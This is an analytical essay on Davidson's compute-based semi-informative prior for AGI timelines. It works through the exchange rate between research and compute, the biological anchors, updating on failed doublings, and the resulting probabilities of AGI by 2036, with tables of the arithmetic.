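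Davidson divides the weight in his compute-based estimate equally between early and late starts, because he finds the brain debugging hypothesis plausible if compute is an important driver of AI progress. The absence of AGI so far doesn't count against a late start, since a forecaster who adopted one would have expected little by 2020. To test this, Davidson gives equal initial weight to the calendar-year prior and a compute prior with a late start, then updates on the failure to build AGI. The weight on the late start rises slightly, from 50% to 55%. When he instead pairs the calendar-year prior with compute priors that start in 1956, the weight on the compute priors falls to between 23% and 43%, because they gave AGI a higher chance of arriving before 2020. The late start also leads to a higher forecast for 2036 than the early one.

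## How likely is the first doubling to produce AGI?

The forecast D/(M + F + D) now has a value for F but still needs one for M, the median number of doublings expected at the outset. With one virtual success, the first doubling has a 1/(M + 1) chance of producing AGI, so choosing either M or that chance determines the other.

We can't estimate the probability that the first doubling produces AGI from the history of other technologies. The calendar-year prior uses past technologies because we can count the years between the start of a field and its success. But medicine and transport had no training runs, so they have no compute doublings to count. AI does have a record of doublings in the compute of its largest training run, but none has produced AGI so far. Davidson thinks researchers could collect data on how many researcher-years other ambitious projects took, and he lists this as future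 work, but he suggests no equivalent for compute.

Instead, he gets M in two ways. One converts the calendar-year probability into compute through researcher-years. The other takes a median from estimates of how much computation brains and nervous systems have done. He calls each "speculative in its own way". Epoch AI considers adjustments of this kind, together with the reference classes, the most important part of the framework.

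### From years to researcher-years

The conversion starts from the central calendar-year figure of 1/300, which implies a median of 299 years. A growing field does far more research in its third century than in its first, so restating those years as an amount of research requires a typical growth rate. Davidson uses 4.3% a year, which is what Bloom and colleagues found for the effective number of researchers in the United States between 1930 and 2014. At that rate, total researcher-years double every

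ln 2 / ln 1.043 = 16.46 years,

and 299 years contain about 18.2 doublings. The first doubling of researcher-years then has a chance of about 1/19, or 5%, of producing AGI. (Davidson's own rough figure is 6%.)

If a field grew at 4.3% a year, the researcher-year and calendar-year priors would give the same forecast for every date. AI has grown faster, at 11% a year in Davidson's central estimate. At that rate, total researcher-years double every 6.6 years, and the 18.2 doublings would take about 121 years.

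The 4.3% growth rate may be too low, because it describes American research as a whole. A few large, slow-growing fields may dominate that average, and small fields may well grow faster. Davidson also tries 8.6%, near the top of the range for individual fields. At that rate, researcher-years double every 8.4 years, the median rises to about 36 doublings, and the researcher-year forecast for 2036 falls from 7.9% to 5.1%. The chance of AGI at each early doubling of compute would also fall by about half.

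A second problem is that the conversion credits all progress in those fields to the number of researchers, even though physicists and chemists also got better instruments. If compute is partly AI's version of a better instrument, the 1/300 already includes some of its benefit. Davidson accepts the general point. He says that forecasters who had fast-growing inputs in mind when they chose their calendar-year probability should put more weight on the calendar-year prior, and that he tried not to have such inputs in mind when choosing his own.

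### From researcher-years to compute

The next step needs an exchange rate between research and compute, which Davidson calls X. One doubling of total researcher-years has the same chance of producing AGI as X doublings of the compute record. His preferred value is 5. The median in compute is then

M = 18.2 × 5 ≈ 91 doublings,

and the first doubling has a chance of about 1/92, or 1.1%.

The table shows how M depends on X and on the calendar-year probability, with the chance of the first doubling in brackets.

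| Calendar-year first-trial probability | X = 1 | X = 5 | X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 6 (1/7) | 30 (1/31) | 60 (1/61) |
| 1/300 | 18 (1/19) | 91 (1/92) | 182 (1/183) |
| 1/1,000 | 61 (1/62) | 303 (1/304) | 607 (1/608) |

Every input here is one that Davidson thinks somebody could reasonably hold, and the chance of the first doubling still varies nearly ninetyfold.

X has a precise meaning if AI technology depends on total researcher-years R and the compute record C through

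A = R^α C^β.

Doubling R multiplies A by 2^α, and X doublings of C multiply it by 2^(βX). The two are equal when X = α/β. (Davidson inverts this ratio in a footnote, giving β/α.) The equation assumes that research and compute can replace each other at a fixed rate in percentage terms. If X is 5, multiplying compute by 32 has the same effect as doubling all the AI research ever done, whether in 1960 or 2020. If this strong assumption fails, X depends on how much research and compute there already is, and Davidson concedes that his definition of X is then ill-posed.

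Davidson argues that compute can matter a great deal even at X = 5, where each doubling is worth little, because there have been so many doublings. After 2009 the compute record doubled about 2.7 times a year, which at X = 5 is worth 0.54 doublings of researcher-years, while the researchers themselves supplied about 0.15 doublings a year. On these figures, compute contributed more than three times as much as research.

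### Where X comes from

The value of 5 rests on one measurement. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much less compute it took in 2019 than in 2012 to match the performance of AlexNet, the network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet labeled photographs from a collection called ImageNet, and its five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained newer networks until each matched that score, and counted the operations. The best, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations per pass.

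A factor of 44 is about 5.5 doublings in efficiency. With 11% growth, total researcher-years doubled about once in the same seven years. So one doubling of research seems to have been worth about 5.5 doublings of compute, and Davidson rounds X to 5. (Seven years at 11% is really 1.05 doublings, which gives 5.2.)

The 44-fold gain depends on some small choices. AlexNet's developers trained it for 90 passes, but it had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have found a 30-fold gain, and X would be 4.7. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how fast a network adjusts during training, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four.

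The choice of task matters more. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in three years, which gives an X of 13 by the same arithmetic. They found even faster gains in Go and Dota, though over a year or less and mostly from single research groups.

They also think that 44 is too low even for image recognition, because the measurement starts with AlexNet and so leaves out whatever AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up earlier systems. They suggest that new capabilities of this kind could be worth a factor of 100 or more. Including a hundredfold gain in the same seven years would raise X to about 11. Davidson agrees that his estimate may be too low, since it ignores the discovery of new architectures.

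There is also a reason to think X is too high. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute. Davidson attributes the whole gain in efficiency to the growth in research, but some of it probably came from having larger computers for experiments.

### Newer estimates

Later work mostly points to faster algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA language models. The members of each family share a training recipe and differ in compute, so they show how much capability extra compute buys by itself. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models, improvements other than compute added 0.297 units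 a year. To get the same effect from compute alone, developers would have had to multiply it every year by

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

Sixfold a year is 2.6 doublings. If researcher-years still grow at 11%, X comes out at about 17, more than three times Davidson's value.

Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 times a year, so the central figure is very uncertain. The three model families imply gains of about 5, 4 and 20 times. Ho and colleagues distrust the highest estimate, which comes from LLaMA 3.1, but the other two would still put X between 13 and 15. Their measure is also broader than the one for AlexNet because it counts better training data as algorithmic progress. In addition, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which uses extra compute when it answers. Some of the apparent gain in algorithms may therefore come from this extra compute,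 which training compute figures don't include.

Two broader summaries give lower or overlapping figures. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews earlier measurements across computer science and finds that better algorithms often double the effective compute for a task every one to two years, though some fields stagnate and others improve much faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gain in AI at a factor of roughly two to six a year. The table converts each estimate into a value for X, assuming 11% growth in researcher-years, and then into the chance that the first doubling produces AGI.

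| Estimate | Efficiency doublings per year | X | M | First doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 0.78 | 5.2 | 94 | 1/95 |
| Hernandez and Brown, translation | 2.0 | 13 | 238 | 1/239 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, many fields | 0.5 to 1 | 3.3 to 6.6 | 60 to 121 | 1/61 to 1/122 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1 to 2.6 | 6.6 to 17 | 121 to 312 | 1/122 to 1/313 |
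| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.6 | 17 | 312 | 1/313 |

The growth rate of research is just as uncertain. Davidson's 11% is based on growth in the number of peer-reviewed AI papers over twenty years. His other sources give figures from 3% (growth in AI publications over the 2010s, according to the OECD) to 21% (growth in attendance at the largest conferences from 2011 to 2018). If algorithms improve sixfold a year, X would be 61 with 3% growth in researcher-years and 9 with 21% growth.

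The AI workforce has probably grown faster since 2020 than before, which would lower X. But the effect takes time, because X depends on all research done so far, not just on the current workforce. Suppose the workforce grew at 11% a year until 2020 and at 21% for the next five years. Total research would have grown at only about 13% a year over those five years, and X would be about 14. Bringing X back to 5 would take a very large surge in hiring.

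### Faster algorithms, lower forecast

AI algorithms are improving three times as fast as Davidson thought, yet plugging the newer X into the compute prior lowers the probability of AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that 59 doublings have failed and 20 more are coming. The chance of AGI during those 20 doublings is about 12% with X at 5 and about 5% with the newer X of 17.

At 11% growth, AI needs 121 years to complete the median of 18.2 doublings in researcher-years. If algorithms double in efficiency 0.78 times a year, as in the AlexNet measurement, those 121 years of research are equivalent to about 94 doublings of compute. If they double 2.6 times a year, the same research is equivalent to about 312. The conversion measures how much compute it would take to replace 121 years of AI research, so the total is higher when researchers are more productive.

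Researchers keep improving algorithms while compute grows, but the compute prior counts only the growth in compute as trials. Averaging it with the researcher-year prior, as Davidson does in his overall estimate, doesn't correct this. When algorithms improve faster, the compute forecast falls, while the researcher-year forecast stays the same because it counts researcher-years regardless of how much each one achieves. The average therefore falls too.

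A high X justifies part of the drop. If better algorithms explain more of AI's past progress, then compute explains less, and a doubling of compute alone deserves a lower chance. But it is a mistake to read the result as a forecast for AGI, because it leaves out algorithms, which have just turned out to be more productive. So it seems wrong to update X to 17 and change nothing else.

### Counting labour and compute together

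Davidson suggests a remedy in his list of future research, without working it out. A trial could be a 1% increase in a mixture of the two inputs,

A = L^α C^(1−α),

where L stands for labour and C for compute. The exponent follows from X, since α/(1 − α) = X. With X at 5, α is 0.83, and with X at 17 it is 0.94. Davidson leaves open how to choose the first-trial probability for such a mixture.

The simplest choice is to keep the median of 18.2 doublings of researcher-years and let each doubling of compute count as 1/X of a doubling. (This assumes that past fields had no comparable second input, which is the problem with instruments again.) At 11% growth, researcher-years doubled 9.6 times between 1956 and 2020 and will double 2.4 more times by 2036. Add the 59 failed doublings of compute and the 20 to come, and the chance of AGI is

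(2.4 + 20/X) / (18.2 + 9.6 + 59/X + 2.4 + 20/X).

This gives 14% when X is 5 and 10% when X is 17. The forecast still falls as algorithms improve, but by much less, and it can never fall below 8%, the forecast from researcher-years alone. So the joint trial solves only part of the problem. The rest comes from measuring the median in research, so more productive research only makes compute look less valuable.

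Measuring in compute reverses the effect. Hernandez and Brown define "effective compute" as the operations in a training run multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. They estimate that between 2012 and 2018 the compute used in the largest experiments grew 300,000 times and algorithms became 25 times more efficient. Together, these increased effective compute 7.5 million times, or about 23 doublings, of which between four and five came from algorithmic efficiency. They describe this calculation as more speculative than the rest of their paper.

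If each doubling of effective compute is a trial and the median stays fixed, faster algorithmic progress adds trials and raises the forecast, even if the forecaster increases the number of past failures in the same proportion. This seems the more sensible behaviour. But the forecaster then needs a median in FLOP, for the algorithms of a particular year, and can't get one from the record of past technologies.

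### Medians from biology

Davidson's other method does give a median in FLOP, measured in ordinary compute, which doesn't account for better algorithms. It uses two biological quantities, which he calls anchors.

The lifetime anchor takes human learning as its model. A child's brain becomes generally intelligent through the computation it does while growing up, so perhaps AI developers will need about as much. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain does about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years, which last roughly 10^9 seconds. Developers might need less than this or they might need more, so Davidson assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time the record reaches that level. Counting from the $1 start in 1956,

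M = log₂(10^24 / (6.5 × 10^5)) ≈ 60,

which gives the first doubling a chance of about 1/61.

The evolutionary anchor is much more demanding. Evolution also produced general intelligence, and Cotra's draft report puts the computation in all the nervous systems involved at 10^41 FLOP. Davidson again assumes a 50% chance by that level, but he combines it with the late start at 10^21 FLOP:

M = log₂(10^41 / 10^21) ≈ 66,

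for a first-doubling chance of about 1/67.

These chances are about 1.5 times Davidson's central figure from the conversion. He considers that close enough to keep the biological method, even though it "departs somewhat from the spirit of the report". He says the conversion isn't strictly allowed either, because X comes from a result in AI research.

The similarity of the two medians is weaker evidence than it looks. The anchors are seventeen orders of magnitude apart, and their medians are close mainly because Davidson starts counting fifteen orders of magnitude later for the larger one. The table shows M for every combination of anchor and start and, in brackets, the chance that the first doubling produces AGI.

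| Anchor | Count from $1 in 1956 | Count from 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, 10^24 FLOP | 60 (1/61) | 10 (1/11) |
| Evolution, 10^41 FLOP | 117 (1/118) | 66 (1/67) |

Davidson uses the top left and the bottom right. He leaves out the top right because its assumptions conflict and because it would put half of the probability within three orders of magnitude of the late start, which is far too confident for such speculative hypotheses. He also finds it natural to pair the other two hypotheses because he considers them conservative and the lifetime anchor aggressive. He doesn't discuss the bottom left, which seems a coherent view for someone who takes evolution as the guide but doubts that AGI needs as much computation as a brain. It would give the first doubling a probability slightly below the conversion's 1/92.

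Errors in the biology matter little. If Carlsmith's estimate is a hundred times too high or too low, the median for the lifetime anchor moves by fewer than seven doublings, to 54 or 67. The 50% is a bigger worry. For the lifetime anchor, it amounts to saying that nobody knows whether AGI needs more or less compute than a child's brain. For the evolutionary anchor, a reader might put the chance of success much higher, perhaps at 90%, because the compute would match all of evolution.

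Davidson anticipates this objection, answering that he wanted a conservative hypothesis and that the framework handles end-points badly. Its distributions have very long tails, so leaving only 10% of the probability beyond 10^41 FLOP requires concentrating probability near the start. The median would have to be about 7 doublings above 10^21 FLOP, implying a 50% chance of AGI by 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than GPT-3 used. For anyone that confident in the end-point, he instead recommends a distribution that spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP. If 20% is reserved for the possibility that AGI needs even more compute than evolution did, the first doubling has about a 1.2% chance, or 1/83, of producing AGI.

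## What probability of AGI by 2036 does the compute prior give?

The forecast formula, D/(M + F + D), follows from a simpler one. With one virtual success, the chance that the first x doublings all fail is

M / (M + x).

This equals 1 before any doublings and one half after M of them, as the definition of a median requires. Reaching 2020 without AGI meant F failed doublings, which had a chance of M/(M + F). Reaching 2036 without it would mean F + D failed doublings, with a chance of M/(M + F + D). Dividing the chance for 2036 by the chance for 2020 gives the probability that the next D doublings fail, given that F already have:

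(M + F) / (M + F + D).

The probability of AGI by 2036 is the remainder:

P = D / (M + F + D).

M and F appear only as a sum, so one failed doubling lowers the forecast as much as one extra doubling in the initial median. With M at 91 and F at 59, a forecaster in 2020 has the same expectations as someone who has seen no failures and starts with a median of 150 doublings. Multiplying GPT-3's compute by 2^150 gives more than 10^68 FLOP, which is over 10^27 times the evolutionary anchor's 10^41 FLOP. So the forecast for 2036 covers only the early part of a very long distribution.

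### Two scenarios for 2036

To calculate D, Davidson assumes that compute becomes 100 times cheaper between 2020 and 2036, following tentative projections in Cotra's draft report. That alone adds 6.6 doublings. The largest training run of 2036 costs $100 million in his low-spending scenario and $100 billion in his high-spending scenario.

| | Low scenario | High scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $100 million | $100 billion |
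| Compute of the largest run | 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 6.5 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Doublings from cheaper compute | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Doublings from higher spending | 4.4 | 14.4 |
| D | 11.1 | 21.1 |

With the central inputs, the forecast is

11.1 / (90.8 + 58.7 + 11.1) = 6.9%

in the low scenario and

21.1 / (90.8 + 58.7 + 21.1) = 12%

in the high one. Spending a thousand times as much doesn't even double the probability, because a factor of a thousand is only ten doublings.

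Davidson calls $100 million conservative, and it clearly was. At the 2012 to 2018 pace, spending would have passed it in under three years. The $100 billion comes from the high end of Cotra's tentative forecast. Davidson thinks investors would pay that much only if earlier systems had already proved profitable, so the high scenario partly assumes that AI is going well.

Neither scenario assumes fast growth by recent standards. The low one has 0.7 doublings a year, below the average of 0.92 since 1956. The high one has 1.3, about half the rate after 2009. The assumed fall in prices is also slower than the historical one, which was eleven orders of magnitude in 64 years, or 2.75 every sixteen years. If prices kept falling at the historical rate, the two forecasts would rise to about 8% and 14%.

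### Checking the formula

Davidson computes his forecasts with trials of 0.01%, but the formula in doublings reproduces them closely. This table uses the central calendar-year probability of 1/300.

| X | M | Low: formula | Low: published | High: formula | High: published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12.6% | 13% | 21.5% | 22% |
| 5 | 91 | 6.9% | 7.0% | 12.3% | 13% |
| 10 | 182 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 8.1% | 8.1% |

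Readers who look up the originals should know that he mislabels his table for the high scenario. Its heading says "$100 million", but it should say $100 billion, as his text does and as the figures require. (For X = 5, one of his footnotes also has 6.9% and 12% in place of 7.0% and 13%.)

Raising X from 1 to 10 makes M ten times larger but cuts the forecast by less than a factor of three, because the denominator also includes the 59 failed doublings. These matter most when M is small. They also limit the forecast to at most 16% in the low scenario and 26% in the high one, which are the values the formula would give if M were zero, meaning near-certainty in 1956 that AGI would come almost immediately.

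A low X can offset a low calendar-year probability, because only the resulting M affects the forecast. Someone who starts from 1/3,000 per calendar year gets 0.5% by 2036 from the calendar-year prior. If that person also thinks X is 1, M is 182 and the compute prior gives 8.1% in the high scenario. Someone who starts from 1/300 and thinks X is 10 gets the same 8.1%.

### Why the evolutionary anchor gives the higher forecast

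The two biological anchors give higher probabilities of AGI by 2036 than the conversion from researcher-years. The evolutionary anchor gives a higher probability than the lifetime anchor, even though it puts even odds seventeen orders of magnitude of compute later.

| | Lifetime anchor | Evolutionary anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Count begins at | $1 in 1956 | 10^21 FLOP |
| M | 60 | 66 |
| F | 59 | 8 |
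| Chance of AGI by 2020, before any failures | 49% | 11% |
| Chance of the next doubling, after the failures | 1/120 | 1/76 |
| 2036, low scenario | 8.9% | 13% |
| 2036, high scenario | 16% | 22% |

(The 2036 figures are the published ones. The formula matches them for the evolutionary anchor but gives 8.5% and 15% for the lifetime anchor, so Davidson probably used slightly different inputs there.)

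The medians in doublings are nearly equal, so nearly all of the difference comes from F. Under the lifetime anchor, AGI had about an even chance of arriving by 2020, so its absence is strong evidence that the chance per doubling is low. The estimate falls by about half, from 1/61 to 1/120. Under the evolutionary anchor, AGI had only an 11% chance of arriving by 2020, so the estimate falls only slightly, from 1/67 to 1/76.

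The evolutionary anchor's higher forecast comes mostly from the late start of its count. If the count began in 1956, with even odds still at 10^41 FLOP, M would be 117 and F would be 59. The forecasts would be 5.9% and 11%, below those of the lifetime anchor and the central conversion. Averaged over the two scenarios, the late start raises the evolutionary forecast from about 8% to about 17%. Davidson puts the effect at five points, from 12% to 17%. The formula gives roughly his result if M stays at 66 when the start moves to 1956, but that would lower the point of even odds from 10^41 to about 10^26 FLOP.

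The long tail also gives an odd result for the lifetime anchor. GPT-3 used about a third of the compute at which this anchor puts even odds on AGI, so only 1.7 doublings remained in 2020 before that point. The chance of AGI during those doublings is just 1.4%, because the prior assigns nearly all of the 50% to smaller amounts of compute than GPT-3 used, including amounts that no one would think sufficient for AGI.

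### The 15% estimate and its range

To get a single figure, Davidson weights the low and high scenarios equally, then averages four versions of the compute forecast: the conversion with X at 5, the lifetime anchor, the evolutionary anchor, and the even spread over orders of magnitude that he recommends to anyone confident in the evolutionary end-point.

| Version | Start of the count | AGI by 2036 |
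|---|---|---|
| Conversion, X = 5 | 1956 | 11% |
| Lifetime anchor | 1956 | 12% |
| Evolutionary anchor | Late | 18% |
| Even spread over orders of magnitude | Late | 22% |
| Average, as published | Half of each | 15% |

Two of the four versions start late, so late starts get half the weight. The versions that start in 1956 average about 12%, and the late ones about 20%. The 15% is therefore a compromise between counting training runs below 10^21 FLOP as real attempts at AGI and excluding them. Anyone with a firm view on whether they count has a reason to use 12% or 20% instead.

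His range of 2% to 25% comes from choosing several inputs that all lower the forecast or all raise it. For the low end, he combines a calendar-year probability of 1/1,000 with an X of 10 and the low scenario, which gives an M of 607 and a forecast of 1.6%. For the high end, he combines 1/100 with an X of 1 and the high scenario, which gives an M of 6 and a forecast of 25%. Both ends count from 1956. With optimistic inputs and a late start, he gets as much as 28%.

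The failures since 1956 barely change the low forecast but greatly reduce the high one. With M at 607, the low scenario gives 1.6% after 59 failed doublings and would give 1.8% without them. With M at 6, the high scenario gives 25% after the failures and would give 78% without them. As when calendar years are the trials, the low forecast comes from a prior that was pessimistic from the start, and the record of failure mostly rules out very high forecasts.

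Published summaries give slightly different ranges. Epoch AI also gives 2% to 25%, while *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's shorter account of the work, gives 2% to 22%. Its upper end is lower because it allows for the possibility of fewer virtual successes. One table in the full report makes the same allowance for the central figure, lowering it from 15% to 13%, but the conclusion returns to 15%.

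### Half a virtual success

The forecasts so far use one virtual success. For v virtual successes, and with the first-trial probability held fixed, the forecast becomes

P = 1 − [(vM + F) / (vM + F + D)]^v.

Setting v to 1 gives the simpler formula. For other values of v, M is no longer the median, just the number that corresponds to the chosen first-trial probability. Here M is still 91. With v at 0.5, the central conversion gives 4.9% in the low scenario and 8.8% in the high one, down from 6.9% and 12%.

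Davidson reports the effect on his combined estimates. The brackets show the results with half the weight on a late start.

| Compute estimate | 1 virtual success | 0.5 virtual successes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Central | 12% (15%) | 9.2% (14%) |
| High | 22% (25%) | 13% (22%) |

The change lowers the high estimate a lot and the low one very little, because it matters most where the failures were most surprising. A late start keeps the forecast higher because only 8 failures then count against it.

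These drops are probably too large. Halving the virtual successes while keeping the first-trial probability fixed also makes early success less likely. A forecaster who chose the first-trial probability to match a given chance of success over a long period of effort would therefore have to raise it. If the median stays at 91 doublings, half a virtual success lowers the central conversion only to 5.7% and 10%. Davidson considers half a virtual success and a late start about equally plausible, and lets their opposite effects roughly cancel.

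### How failure counts against the compute prior

So far, failures have lowered the chance per doubling within the compute prior. They also bear on whether to use that prior at all. Someone in 1956 who counted doublings, with M at 91, would have put the chance of AGI by 2020 at

F / (M + F) = 59/150 = 39%.

A prior that counts calendar years, starting from 1/300, would have given AGI a 64/363 chance, or 18%. AGI did not arrive, which had a 61% chance under the compute prior and an 82% chance under the calendar-year prior. A forecaster who began with equal confidence in the two priors should now weight them 61 to 82, or about 43% for the compute prior and 57% for the calendar-year prior.

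Updating within each prior uses the failures as evidence about how hard AGI is, and comparing the priors uses them as evidence about which way of counting effort gives better predictions, so the same failures are not counted twice.

Davidson uses a thought experiment to show why the weights must change. Suppose a button either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one, and Alex thinks the two cases are equally likely. If he never revises that split, he gives each of the first three presses a 25% chance of a sound, which implies a 58% chance of hearing at least one. But he is also 50% sure that the button never makes a sound. These beliefs contradict each other, and someone could exploit them by offering Alex a series of bets that guarantees him an overall loss. The contradiction disappears if each silent press makes him more confident that the button never makes a sound.

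Revising the weights has a modest effect on the AGI forecast for the central inputs. In the high scenario, an equal mixture of the compute prior and the calendar-year prior gives a 8.4% chance of AGI by 2036 with fixed weights and 7.8% with revised ones. The effect is much larger when X is 1. That version of the compute prior put the chance of AGI by 2020 at 76%, so its share of the mixture falls from 50% to 23%, and the combined forecast drops from 13% to 8.3%.

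A late start largely avoids this penalty. The formula raises the evolutionary anchor's share to only 52%. Davidson reports 55%, which is the figure one would get by ignoring the 8 doublings after the late start that failed to produce AGI.

### If AGI might be impossible

As he did with the calendar-year prior, Davidson tests the effect of giving 20% initial weight to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. If that hypothesis were true, every doubling would be certain to fail, so each failed doubling increases its weight.

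For the central conversion in the high scenario, the failures raise its weight to 29%, and the forecast for 2036 falls from 13% to 8.9%. With X at 1, the weight reaches 50% and the forecast halves, from 22% to 11%. The evolutionary anchor gives the smallest proportional fall, from 22% to 17%, with a weight of 22%.

The result for X = 1 seems hard to accept. A run of failures that began with systems using less compute than a pocket calculator shouldn't persuade anyone that AGI has an even chance of being impossible. A more natural conclusion is that the first-trial probability was too high. Davidson draws a similar lesson from the calendar-year version, where first-trial probabilities above 1/20 produce implausibly large shifts towards impossibility. He also thinks the initial weight on AGI being impossible should be fairly small, because human beings show that general intelligence is possible.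 His central estimate uses 10%.

### The compute prior's share of the overall 8%

For his overall estimate, Davidson initially weights the calendar-year, researcher-year and compute priors at 30% each, and AGI being impossible at 10%. He divides the compute share among the conversion and the two anchors. He sets all these weights by intuition. He also assumes that the largest run of 2036 costs $1 billion, which makes D equal to 14.4.

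The table applies the formula to each part to show where the total comes from. The last column is each forecast multiplied by its weight after updating on the failures up to 2020.

| Hypothesis | Initial weight | Weight after failures | AGI by 2036 | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar-year prior | 30% | 33% | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| Researcher-year prior | 30% | 26% | 8.0% | 2.1 |
| Compute, conversion with X = 5 | 5% | 4% | 8.8% | 0.4 |
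| Compute, lifetime anchor | 10% | 7% | 11% | 0.7 |
| Compute, evolutionary anchor | 15% | 18% | 16% | 2.9 |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 13% | 0% | 0 |

The total is about 7.4%. Davidson prints 7.5% in one place and 7.3% in another, and rounds his headline figure to 8%.

The compute prior has less than a third of the weight but contributes just over half of the probability. The evolutionary anchor alone contributes nearly 40% of it, more than any other line in the table, and its forecast is high mainly because of the late start. Leaving out the compute prior and keeping the other initial weights in proportion would lower the overall estimate to about 5%.

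Davidson's overall range is 1% to 18%. To get 1%, he gives the compute prior no weight and relies on the other two priors, with a calendar-year probability of 1/1,000, half a virtual success and a 20% initial weight on impossibility. To get 18%, he gives the compute prior 40% of the initial weight, uses the high scenario and starts most of the counts late. Compute then accounts for about 8 of the 18 percentage points, and most of the rest comes from a researcher-year prior that starts in 2000.

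## Why does the probability gather in the 2020s and 2030s?

The compute prior attaches probabilities to doublings and contains no dates. To get dates, a forecaster has to say how many doublings will happen each year. If the record doubles g times in the coming year, putting g in place of D in the forecast formula gives the yearly chance, which is the probability that AGI arrives in that year if it has not arrived before:

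g / (M + F + g).

The yearly chance is close to g/(M + F), because g is small next to M + F. At the end of 2020, M + F was about 150 with the central conversion (X = 5), so one doubling a year gives a chance of about 0.7%, and two give about 1.3%.

The denominator changes slowly because it includes every doubling so far plus the initial median. Even a very fast year adds only about 2% to it. The numerator can triple from one year to the next if developers start spending more, so sudden changes in the yearly chance come almost entirely from changes in the pace of compute growth.

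Here are the yearly chances at the growth rates from the earlier sections. The last row assumes that budgets stop rising in 2036 while compute keeps getting 100 times cheaper every sixteen years.

| Period | Doublings per year | Yearly chance, compute prior | Yearly chance, calendar-year prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 to 2009 | 0.6 | 0.7%, falling to 0.5% | 0.33%, falling to 0.28% |
| 2009 to 2020 | 2.7 | 2.2%, falling to 1.8% | 0.28% |
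| 2020 to 2036, high scenario | 1.3 | 0.9%, falling to 0.8% | 0.27%, falling to 0.26% |
| 2036 to 2052, flat budgets | 0.4 | 0.24%, falling to 0.23% | 0.26%, falling to 0.25% |

The yearly chance of AGI more than quadrupled around 2009, so probability began to gather well before the 2020s. Someone using the compute prior at the end of 2009, and knowing how fast the record was about to grow, would have given AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2020. Under the calendar-year prior, the chance over those eleven years was 3%. AGI did not arrive, so a forecaster in 2020 can rule those years out, and the remaining years with an unusually high chance are those in which fast growth continues.

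The yearly chance assumes that AGI has not already arrived, so it differs from the probability that someone in 1956 would have given to a particular year. AGI can arrive in 2030 only if every earlier doubling fails. Davidson thinks it could be reasonable to consider AGI more likely in 2030 than in 1960, since researchers will put in far more effort in 2030, and he suggests compute trials as one way to represent this. Whether compute trials make 2030 more likely depends on the growth rate. In the high scenario, with growth spread evenly, the yearly chance is 0.6% in 1960 and 0.8% in 2030. But the forecaster of 1956 sees only a 56% chance of reaching 2030 without AGI, and so gives about 0.5% to 2030 and still gives 0.6% to 1960.

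### What fast growth does to the level

If the record had doubled at the historical average of 0.92 times a year every year since 1956, the yearly chance would have started at 1.0% and fallen to 0.6% by 2021. At a constant 2.7 doublings a year, it would have started at 2.9% and fallen to 1.0%. At either rate, the chance falls gradually from the first year, and no later decade stands out from its neighbours.

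Steady growth in compute also limits the yearly chance of AGI. A faster rate adds more trials each year, but it also means more failures already on the record. After 64 years at any constant rate, the yearly chance cannot exceed 1/65, or about 1.5%. The actual record allows a higher chance only because growth was slow for the first fifty years. If compute had kept doubling 2.7 times a year after 2020, the chance for 2021 would have been 1.8%.

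The calendar-year prior has a median of 299 years and the compute prior a median of 91 doublings, so one doubling counts as much as 3.3 calendar-year trials. If compute had doubled once every 3.3 years since 1956, the two priors would give the same forecast for every date.

Compute doubled much faster than that. The 59 failed doublings are worth about 193 failed years, though only 64 years had passed. A forecaster who counts doublings has therefore seen three times as much failure and should now expect less from each trial. A year's worth of trials has about a 1/492 chance of success, compared with 1/364 under the calendar-year prior. But each calendar year now brings several years' worth of trials, which raises the chance of AGI in that year.

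The two effects cancel in 2020 if the compute record doubles 0.41 times a year, or once every 2.4 years. If it doubles faster, the compute prior gives a higher chance of AGI that year than the calendar-year prior does. At the historical average growth rate, the compute prior gives a 0.6% chance per year, more than twice the calendar-year figure.

### Only a change of pace favours a decade

In the high scenario, the record doubles 21 times between 2020 and 2036, and the chance of AGI in that period is 12%. If the record doubled another 21 times by 2052, the chance of AGI in those sixteen years, given none before, would be 11%. Both periods would have a high chance of AGI, and neither would stand out.

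But the second period could hardly go that way. Fourteen of the 21 doublings come from higher spending. Repeating that rise would take the budget of the largest run from $100 billion to about $2.2 quadrillion, nearly twenty times what the whole world now produces in a year. Suppose instead that the budget stays at $100 billion after 2036 and only the price of compute keeps falling. The next sixteen years then bring 6.6 doublings, and the chance of AGI is

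6.6 / (90.8 + 58.7 + 21.1 + 6.6) = 3.7%.

The next table compares this prior with the others. The researcher-year figures are based on the number of AI researchers growing by 11% a year until 2036 and by 4.3% a year afterwards, roughly the rates Davidson assumes for his long-range forecasts.

| Prior | 2020 to 2036 | 2036 to 2052, given no AGI before |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 4.2% | 4.1% |
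| Researcher-years | 8.0% | 5.5% |
| Compute, low scenario | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Compute, high scenario | 12% | 3.7% |

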